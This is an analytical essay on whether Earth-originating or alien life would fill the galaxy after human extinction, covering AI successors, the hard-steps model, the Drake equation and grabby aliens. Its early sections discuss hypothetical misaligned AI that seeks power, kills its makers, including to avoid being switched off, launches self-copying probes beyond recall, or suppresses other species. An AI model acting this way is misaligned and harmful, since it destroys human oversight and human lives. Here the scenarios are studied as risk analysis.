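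Two of the biases Gallow describes conflict when an AI could expand. Launching probes gives it more choices later, but also leaves more to chance, since nobody can predict what the copies will do over a million years. When critics raised this conflict for power-seeking plans in general, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

Gallow's results do not favour staying at home either. He proves that if Sia has *n* options, each with distinct consequences, she has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given one. If her options are to launch probes, stay put or shut herself down, she has at least a 25% chance of launching the probes.

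Random desires may also be a poor model of a real AI. In Gallow's model, how much Sia likes a world with a thousand paperclips is unrelated to how much she likes a world with a thousand and one. Training would probably produce more orderly goals, and many orderly goals favor having more of something. Gallow accepts that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside.

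Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the frightening conclusions. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that a rational AI must preserve its goals, on the grounds that an AI that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has.

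If that is right, an AI's interest in expansion might come and go. Over millions of years this would make expansion more likely, because an AI that hadn't expanded could decide to at any time, but one that had launched self-copying probes might be unable to call them back.

The way humanity died would also be evidence about the AI's goals. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, by the Earth scientist Craig Walton, argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. Suppose that half of all powerful AIs want to expand, and that these have a 30% chance of killing everyone, while the others have a 5% chance. If an AI did kill everyone, there would be an 86% chance that it wanted to expand. The figures are invented, but Greenblatt's estimates suggest a similar conclusion, since most of the extinction risk he estimates comes from AIs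 whose industry covers the planet.

This reasoning does not apply if people die in a plague and leave self-sufficient machines behind. It is also weaker for an AI that killed people to avoid being switched off, because their deaths would remove its motive.

### Machines that stay at home or spread unseen

A machine civilisation that stays at home or hides is still an intelligent successor. If it spreads widely in secret, the galaxy is not empty, even if it looks lifeless from outside.

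Surviving machines add to the probability of an empty galaxy only if they stay at home. In an earlier example, machines had a 28% chance of dying out after human extinction. If 10% of the machine lines that survived never left home, the chance that no machine line survived and spread would rise by 7.2 percentage points, to about 35%. The chance that no machine successor survived would still be 28%.

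The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that machines would not necessarily seek to expand. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who competed and spread, but machines will develop by design and might lack the drive to do either. Because they would need neither air nor liquid water, they might leave their planet's surface and spend a billion years quietly thinking.

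Walton replies that natural selection works on anything that copies itself, biological or not, provided that the copies vary, inherit their differences and survive at different rates because of them. Self-copying machines that adapted to local materials would meet these conditions. An AI might try to keep all its copies the same, but messages between distant stars would take thousands of years, and the copies would gradually diverge.

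This reply is convincing for machines that have started to spread, but it does not explain why they would start. Selection cannot act on a single AI that repairs its own parts and never makes independent copies. An AI that does make copies could keep their goals fixed while letting their tools vary. One commenter on Walton's essay added that evolved creatures move to places like the ones they know, and that space might be hostile enough to stop even AIs. Walton answered that an AI able to wipe out humanity could surely manage a trip to the Moon.

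In a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, Sergey Popov gives a different reason for staying at home. As Ivliev describes it, Popov expects civilisations to become too complicated for their members to run, and so to hand more and more decisions to AI. If people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would advise against it. This could explain why a civilisation guided by AI never built an empire. It applies less well to an AI that has outlived its makers, because that AI would act on its own goals, which might give it practical reasons to leave.

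Ivliev accepts that AI would probably end expansion for prestige but thinks it would still make backups. His model starts when a civilisation's machines can mine, build, repair themselves and launch probes away from their home planet, which he thinks humanity might achieve in 50 to 200 years. After that, he says, sending probes to other stars is worthwhile if

*pV* > *c*

where *V* is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, *p* is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would destroy it if it had no backup, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Because *c* is so small, almost any concern for survival would be enough. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes this kind of expansion as simple risk management.

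The inequality leaves out two things. A backup might fail, and it might become an enemy. If *r* is the probability that the backup works, *x* the probability that it turns on its makers and *H* the harm it would then do, the condition becomes

*prV* > *c* + *xH*

Launches that need few resources do not reduce *xH*, because an AI that distrusted its own copies could reasonably refuse to send any, even if launching them took no resources.

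Ivliev would reduce this danger by limiting copying. Each site would build only two or three new probes, and the launching civilisation could shut any of them down. The probes would hibernate for long periods and use little energy, so they would be hard to see. He calculates that a million to a billion sites could exist within a few million years. A billion would be about one for every 250 stars. The galaxy would still be empty if these sites were only archives and could not rebuild a technological civilisation.

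### A ban on leaving

A government could also forbid anyone to leave. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Robin Hanson describes a world government that prevents expansion for as long as life survives, either by blocking the necessary technology or by controlling its use. It might do this because colonists around other stars would be beyond its reach and could become more powerful than it. Hanson does not think such a ban is very likely, and he finds it hard to imagine one lasting. But he also thinks it would be very hard to kill all life on Earth, so he worries about the two outcomes to a similar degree.

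The ban would have to last a very long time. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a yearly chance of failure, *h*, of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A ban that lasted a million years on average would have no realistic chance of lasting a billion.

An AI might maintain the ban better than a human government, because it would not age or hold elections, and its chance of failure might fall as it improved its safeguards. Suppose the yearly risk *h* starts at 0.01% and halves every thousand years. The risks then add up to about 0.14 over all future years, which gives the ban an 87% chance of lasting forever. If *h* stayed at 0.01%, the ban would probably end within 7,000 years. The ban can therefore be permanent only if the AI keeps getting better at preventing its own failure.

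### One faction is enough

A single faction leaving is enough to fill the galaxy, whatever the others want, but explanations for why machines would stay at home usually describe what a typical AI would do. If each group able to launch probes has an independent 1% chance of ever doing so, the chance that nobody leaves is 99% for one group, 37% for a hundred and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. The descendants of a group that left could occupy millions of star systems, compared with one for all the groups that stayed.

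Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons why some group might spread through space. It might want to fill the universe with whatever it values, or to escape from the majority. A civilisation might also spread to protect itself from disasters such as a nearby exploding star, or to claim resources before a rival did. These motives are so different that removing one would have little effect on the others.

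The argument fails if one authority controls every launcher. An AI that had eliminated its rivals, and whose copies all shared its goals, might count as a single group however many computers it ran on. It could watch the whole solar system with delays of only a few hours. But controlling launches would become harder as its economy grew. A faction with a thousandth of the output of a large power station could save enough energy for one of Ivliev's slow probes in about 17 months, and diverting that much energy would be easy to hide in an economy powered by a Dyson swarm.

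Distance would weaken control even more. An order to a colony 1,000 light years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and the colony could have launched its own probes long before then. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast warns that humanity's descendants will eventually be too spread out to coordinate, so any rules meant to bind them all may need to be agreed before that happens. Armstrong and Sandberg think central control could last longer if almost every colony came directly from home, since goals could drift over only a few generations of copies.

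They also describe a government that prevents escape by sending "police probes" to other stars before anyone else can get there. The probes could stay hidden and leave the stars untouched, and with good enough backups they might last indefinitely. But a government that did this would itself have spread through the galaxy. To leave the galaxy empty, a ban would have to stop every probe before it left home.

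The number of AI factions would depend partly on how people died. If one AI killed everyone and destroyed its rivals, it might have sole control of the solar system from the start. If a plague killed everyone after machines had become self-sufficient, many AIs from competing companies and countries might survive, with different goals and their own factories. AI would then remain in the solar system only if all of them chose to stay, or if one gained control of the rest before any launched a probe.

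## Could another intelligent species arise on Earth?

If humanity's machines died out, or stayed on Earth and left the wildlife alone, another animal that could build spacecraft might still evolve. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Robin Hanson argues that most disasters would only delay the spread of life from Earth. Even one that killed every human would leave much other life behind, and he expects Earth to support life for another 1.5 billion years. He thinks evolution would probably produce big brains again in that time, and then something as advanced as humans.

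Hanson's main evidence is that the largest brains on Earth have grown fairly steadily since animals became common about half a billion years ago. A steady rise suggests many easy steps rather than one extremely lucky event, which would more likely have produced a long standstill and then a jump. He thinks civilisation would probably return even after a disaster that killed most animals and plants, because complex cells and sexual reproduction would survive.

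The argument works only for steps that can happen again. *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?* (Hanson, 2020) distinguishes "try-try" steps, which life can attempt repeatedly until one attempt succeeds, from "try-once" steps, which happen at the start or never. The genetic code may be a try-once step, because once all living things shared one code, a rival code had no chance to develop. If technological intelligence were also a try-once step, perhaps because only one kind of body could lead to it, it could not evolve again after that kind of animal was lost. Hanson finds it hard to imagine a try-once step in the last half billion years.

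### How long Earth will stay habitable

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. As Earth warms, rock dissolves faster in rainwater, and this weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air. The loss of carbon dioxide slows the warming, but plants need the gas to grow. Land plants will eventually starve or overheat, and the animals that eat them will die too. Most studies have put this about a billion years away.

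In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) estimate that plants could survive for up to another 1.6–1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier studies assumed. If so, carbon dioxide will fall more slowly and even rise for a while, and plants will last until the heat kills them. Graham and colleagues set the heat limit at 65°C, compared with 50°C in earlier studies. One grass that grows near hot springs can survive 65°C with help from a fungus that carries a virus.

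The newest check, *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025), supports a long future for land plants, with some reservations. It added weathering on the ocean floor, which could shorten plants' future by about 300 million years, and let the supply of carbon dioxide from volcanoes vary at random. With small variations, fewer than 1% of the simulations lost land plants within 800 million years. With the largest variations, 84% did, though variations that large often cut the volcanic supply to almost nothing. Zhu, Graham and Abbot still consider it likely that land plants will last more than a billion years.

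Earth would probably become unsuitable for a technological species before it became unsuitable for plants. An animal with a body like ours could not live in a world that averaged 65°C, and it would also need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years and then fall sharply. But 1% is far too little for people. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports that permanent human settlement needs 53–59% of today's oxygen level and an open fire needs about 88%.

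Ozaki and Reinhard's date for the loss of oxygen could still be too early. They assumed that weathering depends strongly on temperature, and in their model oxygen collapses because plants run short of carbon dioxide. If weathering depends less on temperature, as Graham and colleagues argue, the oxygen might last longer. A billion years is a reasonable round figure, and Hanson's 1.5 billion is optimistic for a species that needs enough oxygen to make fire.

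### The hard-steps model

A billion years is enough only if intelligence usually evolves faster than that. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it usually takes far longer. He began by noting that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, which is similar to the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years, although nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the life of a star.

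Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it took much less time than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. If it took much longer, most stars would die before intelligence evolved on their planets, and on the few planets where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late. Carter thought the third was the most likely.

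He explained the long wait by proposing *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". If intelligence needs *n* of them in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. On the rare planets where all *n* happen within the habitable lifetime *H*, step number *m* happens on average at

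*mH*/(*n* + 1)

The steps are therefore evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gaps between them. Dividing the time already used by the time left gives a quick estimate of *n*. When Carter thought Earth had more than 5 billion years left, he got one or two hard steps. The estimate is four or five if Earth has a billion years left, and two or three if it has 1.86 billion, as Graham and colleagues calculate.

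The chance of another intelligent species arising depends less on how many hard steps there were than on which steps they were. If the last one was the evolution of the complex cell, which has a nucleus and is the basis of all animals and plants, every surviving animal would already be past it, and intelligence might return quickly. But if human intelligence was a hard step, intelligence would have to evolve again against the same odds.

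Hanson uses the even spacing to argue that it was not. If the gaps between hard steps should be about as long as the time remaining, which is 1.5 billion years, he thinks a hard step is unlikely to have happened in the last half billion years. The argument is weaker than it sounds because the gaps vary a lot. If they follow a roughly exponential distribution with an average of 1.5 billion years, 28% will be shorter than half a billion years, and if the average is a billion years, 39% will be. Hanson's case therefore depends mostly on the growth of brains.

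In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed a list of four steps and estimated how long each would usually take: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They first treated every order of magnitude from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years as equally likely, then updated on the dates in the fossil record.

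The dates of the steps made very short waits improbable, but not very long ones. Observers exist only where every step happened in time, so they would find a record like ours even if those steps were very unlikely. Assuming three or four steps, including intelligence, there was an over 99% probability that the steps' rates gave Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligent life.

That result depends heavily on the upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, in a three-step version, they would have to cap each expected wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that Earth's chance of producing intelligent life was above 10%. They think so low a cap would be unreasonable. But their figures cover the whole process from chemistry to people, while a new species would start from living animals and have to repeat only the last part.

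There is little evidence about how long that last part alone, the evolution of intelligence, usually takes. Intelligence appeared about 1.2 billion years after the first firm evidence of sex, and 340 million years after vertebrates reached land. Those dates are consistent with an average wait of a few hundred million years or of a trillion years.

### Was our arrival late because the air was?

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. A step can look unique even if it was not improbable, because other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to take it may have left no room for others to follow.

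They give the example of the chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures sunlight. It descends from a bacterium that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out without leaving fossils, nobody would know about this second case.

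Mills and colleagues attribute the late evolution of humans to environmental changes. Oxygen probably did not stay high enough for people to live until about 400 million years ago, so Earth has suited humans for only the last 9% of its history. If low oxygen caused most of the delay, it would not delay a new intelligent species. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have disproved the hard-steps model or that humans were inevitable.

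They also suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving rivals to extinction. Human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives, with only our own line surviving. Human extinction would then remove an obstacle to another intelligent species. But even if Neanderthals reached such intelligence independently, they started with hands, large brains and upright bodies, so their success would be weak evidence that a more distant relative, such as the raccoon, could do the same.

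Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. He suggests that the photosynthesis that produces oxygen and the complex cell were both unlikely, and that each took hundreds of millions of years or more to transform the planet. If *D* is the total delay, the expected date of the last step becomes

(*nH* + *D*)/(*n* + 1)

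If *D* is 1.5 billion years, the best estimate of *n* falls from four to between two and three. Watson counts the appearance of humans as one of these steps. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years, but we know of only one that did.

Hanson and Watson draw opposite conclusions from the same half billion years, but their evidence is compatible. Big brains might evolve easily while technology remains very unlikely, in which case Hanson's trend would not bring civilisation back. However, Watson probably overstates how many chances there have been, because most animals in that period had tiny brains. If only an animal with a brain like an ape's could develop technology, there have been candidates for tens of millions of years rather than 500 million, which makes a single success much less discouraging.

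### Apes, crows and octopuses

Similar traits often evolve independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues describe similar evidence for parts of intelligence. Crows use tools, and wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze. The octopus uses tools and solves problems, although its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. A survey they quote found no higher mental ability in humans that lacked some precursor in other animals.

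Technology has arisen far less often. The biologist Ernst Mayr, debating the astronomer Carl Sagan, pointed out that only one of perhaps 50 billion species had evolved human intelligence. Sagan replied that with many possible paths, there could be a good chance that one would succeed even if each was unlikely. Mills and colleagues add that an industrial civilisation tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognisable traces. This makes the count of one a little less certain, though there is no sign of an earlier civilisation.

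Each of the leading candidates lacks something. Octopuses cannot light fires underwater, and most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they do not pass on what they learn. Crows have no hands. Chimpanzees are promising because they have hands, tools and complex societies, and shared an ancestor with us only several million years ago. But their line has had as long as ours since the split and still makes only simple tools.

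Language may account for much of the difference. Human speech combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, without any obvious limit. Some researchers think this ability arose suddenly, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that it could have required a rare combination of genes. Others think it evolved gradually by natural selection, as the eye did, in which case apes would have a much better chance of evolving it too. Convergence is therefore a good reason to expect clever animals to evolve, but a much weaker reason to expect a species capable of engineering.

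### Fuel and metal for a second industry

A second civilisation might have to do without the best coal, oil and ore, because humans have already extracted much of what lay near the surface. Reaching the rest often requires deep shafts and powerful pumps. This could be a serious problem for a species that built its first furnaces within a few million years of our extinction.

Human depletion of coal and ores would matter much less to a species that arose tens of millions of years from now. The coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the largest source of coal in the United States, formed about 60 million years ago, after the dinosaurs had died out. Peat forming in swamps now could become coal over a similar period. Erosion would also expose seams and ores that are too deep to reach today.

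Ores are a smaller worry because using a metal does not destroy it. Ruined cities would at first be richer in metal than most mines. Their iron would eventually rust into iron oxide, the main ingredient of iron ore, although much of it would spread too thinly to be worth collecting. Fossil fuels have substitutes. Ironmakers relied on charcoal for most of history, and water wheels drove many early factories.

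Without coal, industry might grow very slowly, but a species with millions of years ahead of it would have enough time for that. Shortages would do the most harm if civilisation returned quickly, for example through the descendants of chimpanzees. Even then, shortages would probably slow it down without stopping it.

### How likely is a return?

Let *T* be the time in which a technological species could still evolve, and *w* the average wait for one. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that at least one appears is

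P(return) = 1 − e^(−*T*/*w*)

If *T* is a billion years, an average wait of half a billion years gives an 86% chance, and an average wait of 5 billion gives 18%. Raising *T* to 1.5 billion years increases these chances only to 95% and 26%, so the length of the wait matters more than the dispute about habitability.

If human intelligence was a hard step in Carter's sense, *w* is longer than Earth's habitable lifetime of about 5.5 billion years, so the chance of intelligence returning within a billion years is below 17%. If Mills and colleagues are right, *w* could be a few hundred million years or less, and intelligence would very likely return in that time.

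Someone who thinks waits of 0.5 and 5 billion years are equally likely should average the probabilities for the two waits, which gives 52%. Averaging the waits before applying the formula would give only 30%.

Assuming a constant chance per year is a simplification. Earth is probably closer to producing engineers now, with apes and crows already here, than it was 400 million years ago. After a disaster that killed all large animals, there might be no real chance of it for tens of millions of years, but even a 100-million-year delay would lower the 86% estimate only to 83%. Large extinctions can also create openings, as the dinosaurs' extinction did for mammals. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that catastrophes could help an unlikely transition occur when an easier transition to an evolutionary dead end would otherwise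 happen first.

The outlook would be much worse if only single-celled life survived. Hanson expects animals to evolve again, but the first animals appeared about a billion years after complex cells did. Low oxygen may have caused much of that delay, and there would be plenty of oxygen this time, at least at first. If the delay had other causes, there might not be enough time for animals to evolve again.

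### A plague and an asteroid

The chance that intelligence would return after human extinction affects which disasters are most important to prevent. In *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, Harling (2020) compares a pathogen that infects only humans with an asteroid 15 kilometres across, assuming that either would end humanity. Apes and other large animals would survive the plague but not the impact. For illustration, Harling gives the pathogen a 1% chance of striking in the next century and the asteroid a 0.01% chance, and supposes that intelligence would fail to return in 70% of cases after the plague and 95% after the asteroid.

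| Disaster | Chance this century | Chance that intelligence never returns | Chance of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only pathogen | 1% | 70% | 0.7% |
| 15 km asteroid | 0.01% | 95% | 0.0095% |

On these figures, the pathogen is 100 times as likely to end humanity but only about 74 times as likely to end intelligence on Earth permanently. Harling concludes that disasters that also threaten other species, such as nuclear war and climate change, deserve somewhat more attention relative to pandemics. Mirror-image bacteria would be an exception among pandemics, because they might also kill much of the animal kingdom.

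The adjustment is small because Harling thinks intelligence is unlikely to return even after the plague. His 70% chance of no return within a billion years of the plague implies an average wait of 2.8 billion years, and his 95% chance after the asteroid implies a wait of nearly 20 billion. Even if the asteroid made a return impossible, the plague would still be 70 times as great a threat. The two would be equally serious only if the average wait after the plague were about 215 million years.

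### Civilisations that destroy themselves

A new civilisation might wipe itself out before it settled other stars. Let *s* be the probability that any one civilisation does so. If each failure leaves enough animals for another attempt, and the species that do not destroy themselves go on to settle other stars, the chance that at least one of them spreads is

1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)*T*/*w*)

The table below sets *T* at a billion years.

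| Average wait for a new civilisation | At least one arises | At least one spreads, if half destroy themselves | At least one spreads, if 90% destroy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| 500 million years | 86% | 63% | 18% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 billion years | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 billion years | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

The chance that humanity would have any successor is the chance that at least one other civilisation arises after it, even if that civilisation later destroys itself.

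Repeated attempts help less if every technological species faces the same danger. Suppose the average wait is half a billion years, and *s* is equally likely to be 10% or 99%. The chance that some civilisation spreads is 83% in the first case and 2% in the second, or 43% on average. Using the average *s* in the formula would instead give 60%. If humans died from something that any industrial species would invent, their extinction would be some evidence for the higher value of *s*.

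### If an AI is still here

A surviving AI could prevent another intelligent species from evolving. If its industry covered the land or boiled the oceans, clever animals would have nowhere to live, so the AI would not need to hunt them down. Harling assumes that an AI which had killed humanity would also kill any equally intelligent species that evolved later. An AI that was indifferent to wildlife and used little land might let such a species evolve, but it could stop that species at any point.

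This matters most if the AI never leaves the solar system. In the earlier example, machines died out after 28% of human extinctions and survived but stayed in the solar system after another 7.2%. Suppose a later species would have a 50% chance of spreading if the machines were gone, but no chance if they were still here. Nothing from Earth would then settle the galaxy after 21.2% of human extinctions, and surviving machines would account for a third of those cases.

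## Would a civilisation from elsewhere fill the galaxy?

Even if nothing from Earth ever reached the stars, another civilisation might spread through the Milky Way. It could arise around one of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars or arrive from another galaxy. The chance of either depends mostly on how often intelligent life begins, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The trouble with best guesses

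The usual starting point is an equation by the astronomer Frank Drake for *N*, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a fraction *f*ₗ of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction *f*ᵢ of the planets with life. A fraction *f*꜀ of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for *L* years on average.

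Most people estimate *N*, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy, by multiplying one best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that this treats every guess as certain. Published estimates of *N* range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and almost two-thirds are above 100. If *N* really were 100, an empty galaxy would be nearly impossible, so the lack of any sign of other civilisations would be very puzzling.

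But an average of 100 civilisations still allows a large chance that the galaxy is empty. For example, the average is 100 if there is a 50% chance that life starts easily and the galaxy has 200 civilisations, and a 50% chance that life almost never starts and the galaxy has none.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligence arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an average of 100 civilisations and a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that there are none. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies accounted for much of it, and the median was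 only about nine.

### The chance that we are alone

Astronomers know roughly how fast stars form, but nobody knows how easily life begins. Its origin may need a very unlikely arrangement of molecules. Sandberg and colleagues therefore give the rate at which life starts a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin per habitable planet. They let *L*, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable, range from 100 years to 10 billion years.

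The mean of *N* came out at 27 million, but the median was 0.32. There was a 52% chance that *N* was below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. There was a 38% chance that *N* was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe, the part whose light has had time to reach us. They then added several kinds of evidence, one at a time:

| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
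|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is much higher because the calculation assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy if they have enough time. If most never try, the absence of settlers is much weaker evidence that we are alone.

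The results also depend on the huge range that Sandberg and colleagues used for the origin of life. As a check, they combined other scientists' published guesses for each factor at random. The chance that we are alone fell from 52% to 30% for the galaxy and from 38% to 10% for the observable universe. The claim that an empty galaxy should not surprise us therefore holds up well, but the claim about the observable universe depends more on their own view of the chemistry of life's origin.

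*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) points out that Drake's equation counts every civilisation in the galaxy, including ours, so the observed total is at least one. That seems to count against extremely low values of *N*, the equation's estimate of that total. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) offers one reply. The universe seems to be much larger than the part we can see, so most regions the size of that part could have no civilisations, and we would necessarily live in an exception. People also disagree about how to count our own existence as evidence, and the choice matters a great deal. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Tristan Cook estimates the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at anywhere from under 0.1% to 95%, depending on that choice and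 on his starting assumptions.

Kipping and Lewis reach a similar conclusion to Sandberg and colleagues with a simpler equation. If *r* is the rate at which civilisations begin at an empty site divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the fraction of sites with a civilisation settles at

*F* = *r*/(1 + *r*)

Suppose *r* could be anything from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely. *F* would then be between 1% and 99% in only about 7% of cases. The galaxy is clearly not full, so it is probably almost empty. It could still contain many civilisations, since even one for every million stars would mean 250,000 in the Milky Way.

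A galaxy with no civilisations now might get some later, so the 52% is not the chance that the galaxy stays empty. If *N* is 0.01 and civilisations last a million years, the galaxy is empty 99% of the time, but a new civilisation begins every 100 million years on average.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models how expanding civilisations would fill the universe over time. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. No species like ours can arise later in space that a grabby civilisation controls. Cook notes that a misaligned AI that destroyed its makers could itself become grabby.

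Hanson and colleagues wanted to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires six hard steps, the chance of it arising grows as the sixth power of time, so a planet that lasted ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce it. Most intelligent species should therefore appear far in the future, around small stars. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date, because if they will soon take all the available space, species like ours can only arise before that happens.

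The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Evidence used to fit it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time | The number of hard steps in Earth's history | A power of about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| When grabby civilisations begin | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date | With a power of 6, half begin 15 to 21 billion years after the Big Bang, which was 13.8 billion years ago |
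| How fast they expand | We see no regions that they have changed | More than half the speed of light |

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating them as evenly spaced. They get about four from the 1.1 billion years they think Earth has left, but twelve or thirteen from the 0.4 billion years before life appeared. They use six as a cautious middle value.

The speed estimate comes from a selection effect. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, many observers would see the regions they had changed before being reached by them, and most of those regions would look larger than the full Moon. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did, so few observers would see it before it arrived. Our seeing none is therefore strong evidence against slow grabby civilisations but weak evidence against fast ones.

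### How far away they are and when they would arrive

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that roughly one arises per million galaxies. By their count of galaxies, neighbouring civilisations would start about 800 million light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives a distance of about a billion light years for an earlier model of the same kind.

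The Milky Way has about 1,000 times as many stars as an average galaxy, but on these figures it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a grabby civilisation. If one ever fills our galaxy, it will probably come from another galaxy.

The model implies that our descendants could meet grabby aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years if our descendants are expanding too. If Earth left no successor, the aliens would have to cover the whole distance, which would take at least twice as long. With a power of six and expansion at half the speed of light, half of the meetings happen between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now. In those cases, the aliens would reach an abandoned Earth after about 1 to 4.5 billion years, or somewhat later because space would expand in the meantime.

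### Civilisations that never expand

Let *R* be the number of civilisations that never become grabby for each one that does. Hanson and colleagues calculate how large *R* would have to be for us to expect other civilisations in the Milky Way, though they do not estimate *R* itself. With a power of six, *R* must be above 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the galaxy. For us to expect one to exist there now, *R* must be above 10 million, even if such civilisations last a million years.

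If humanity is typical, its chance of becoming grabby is 1/*R*. People who expect to find aliens in our galaxy today must therefore accept that almost no civilisation ever expands. The astronomer Avi Loeb took the 10,000 figure to mean that our chance is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, that this is backwards. He argues that if the Milky Way has never had another civilisation, 10,000 is an upper limit on *R*, so our chance could be high.

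Hanson and colleagues fit the timing of grabby civilisations directly, so the estimated arrival times do not depend on *R*. A larger *R* means more failures for each success, but it does not make successes rarer.

### Objections and newer models

The astronomer David Kipping objects that nobody has shown hard steps exist. If there are none, as Mills and colleagues suggest, our early appearance is much less surprising. Kipping adds that red dwarfs, the small stars that last longest, may be unable to support creatures like us, which would also explain it. He thinks civilisations probably don't expand aggressively, though the reason is unknown.

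Hanson answers that ocean planets would avoid most of the problems that red dwarfs cause. He also objects to Kipping's alternative. If intelligence arises easily, the observable universe should contain an enormous number of civilisations, and almost none of them can have expanded. Hanson finds that hard to believe, because rough engineering calculations suggest that interstellar travel is possible.

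Cook's model casts doubt on the deadline too. Under one common way of treating our existence as evidence, he finds about an 85% chance that there will be no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Under another, he is almost certain that there will be many. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that Cook's starting assumptions favour few hard steps and short-lived planets, which would explain why we appeared so early without aliens. Cook agrees that the 85% depends heavily on red dwarfs. If we were certain that their planets could support advanced life, even the first method would favour grabby aliens, so evidence about those planets would help greatly to settle the dispute.

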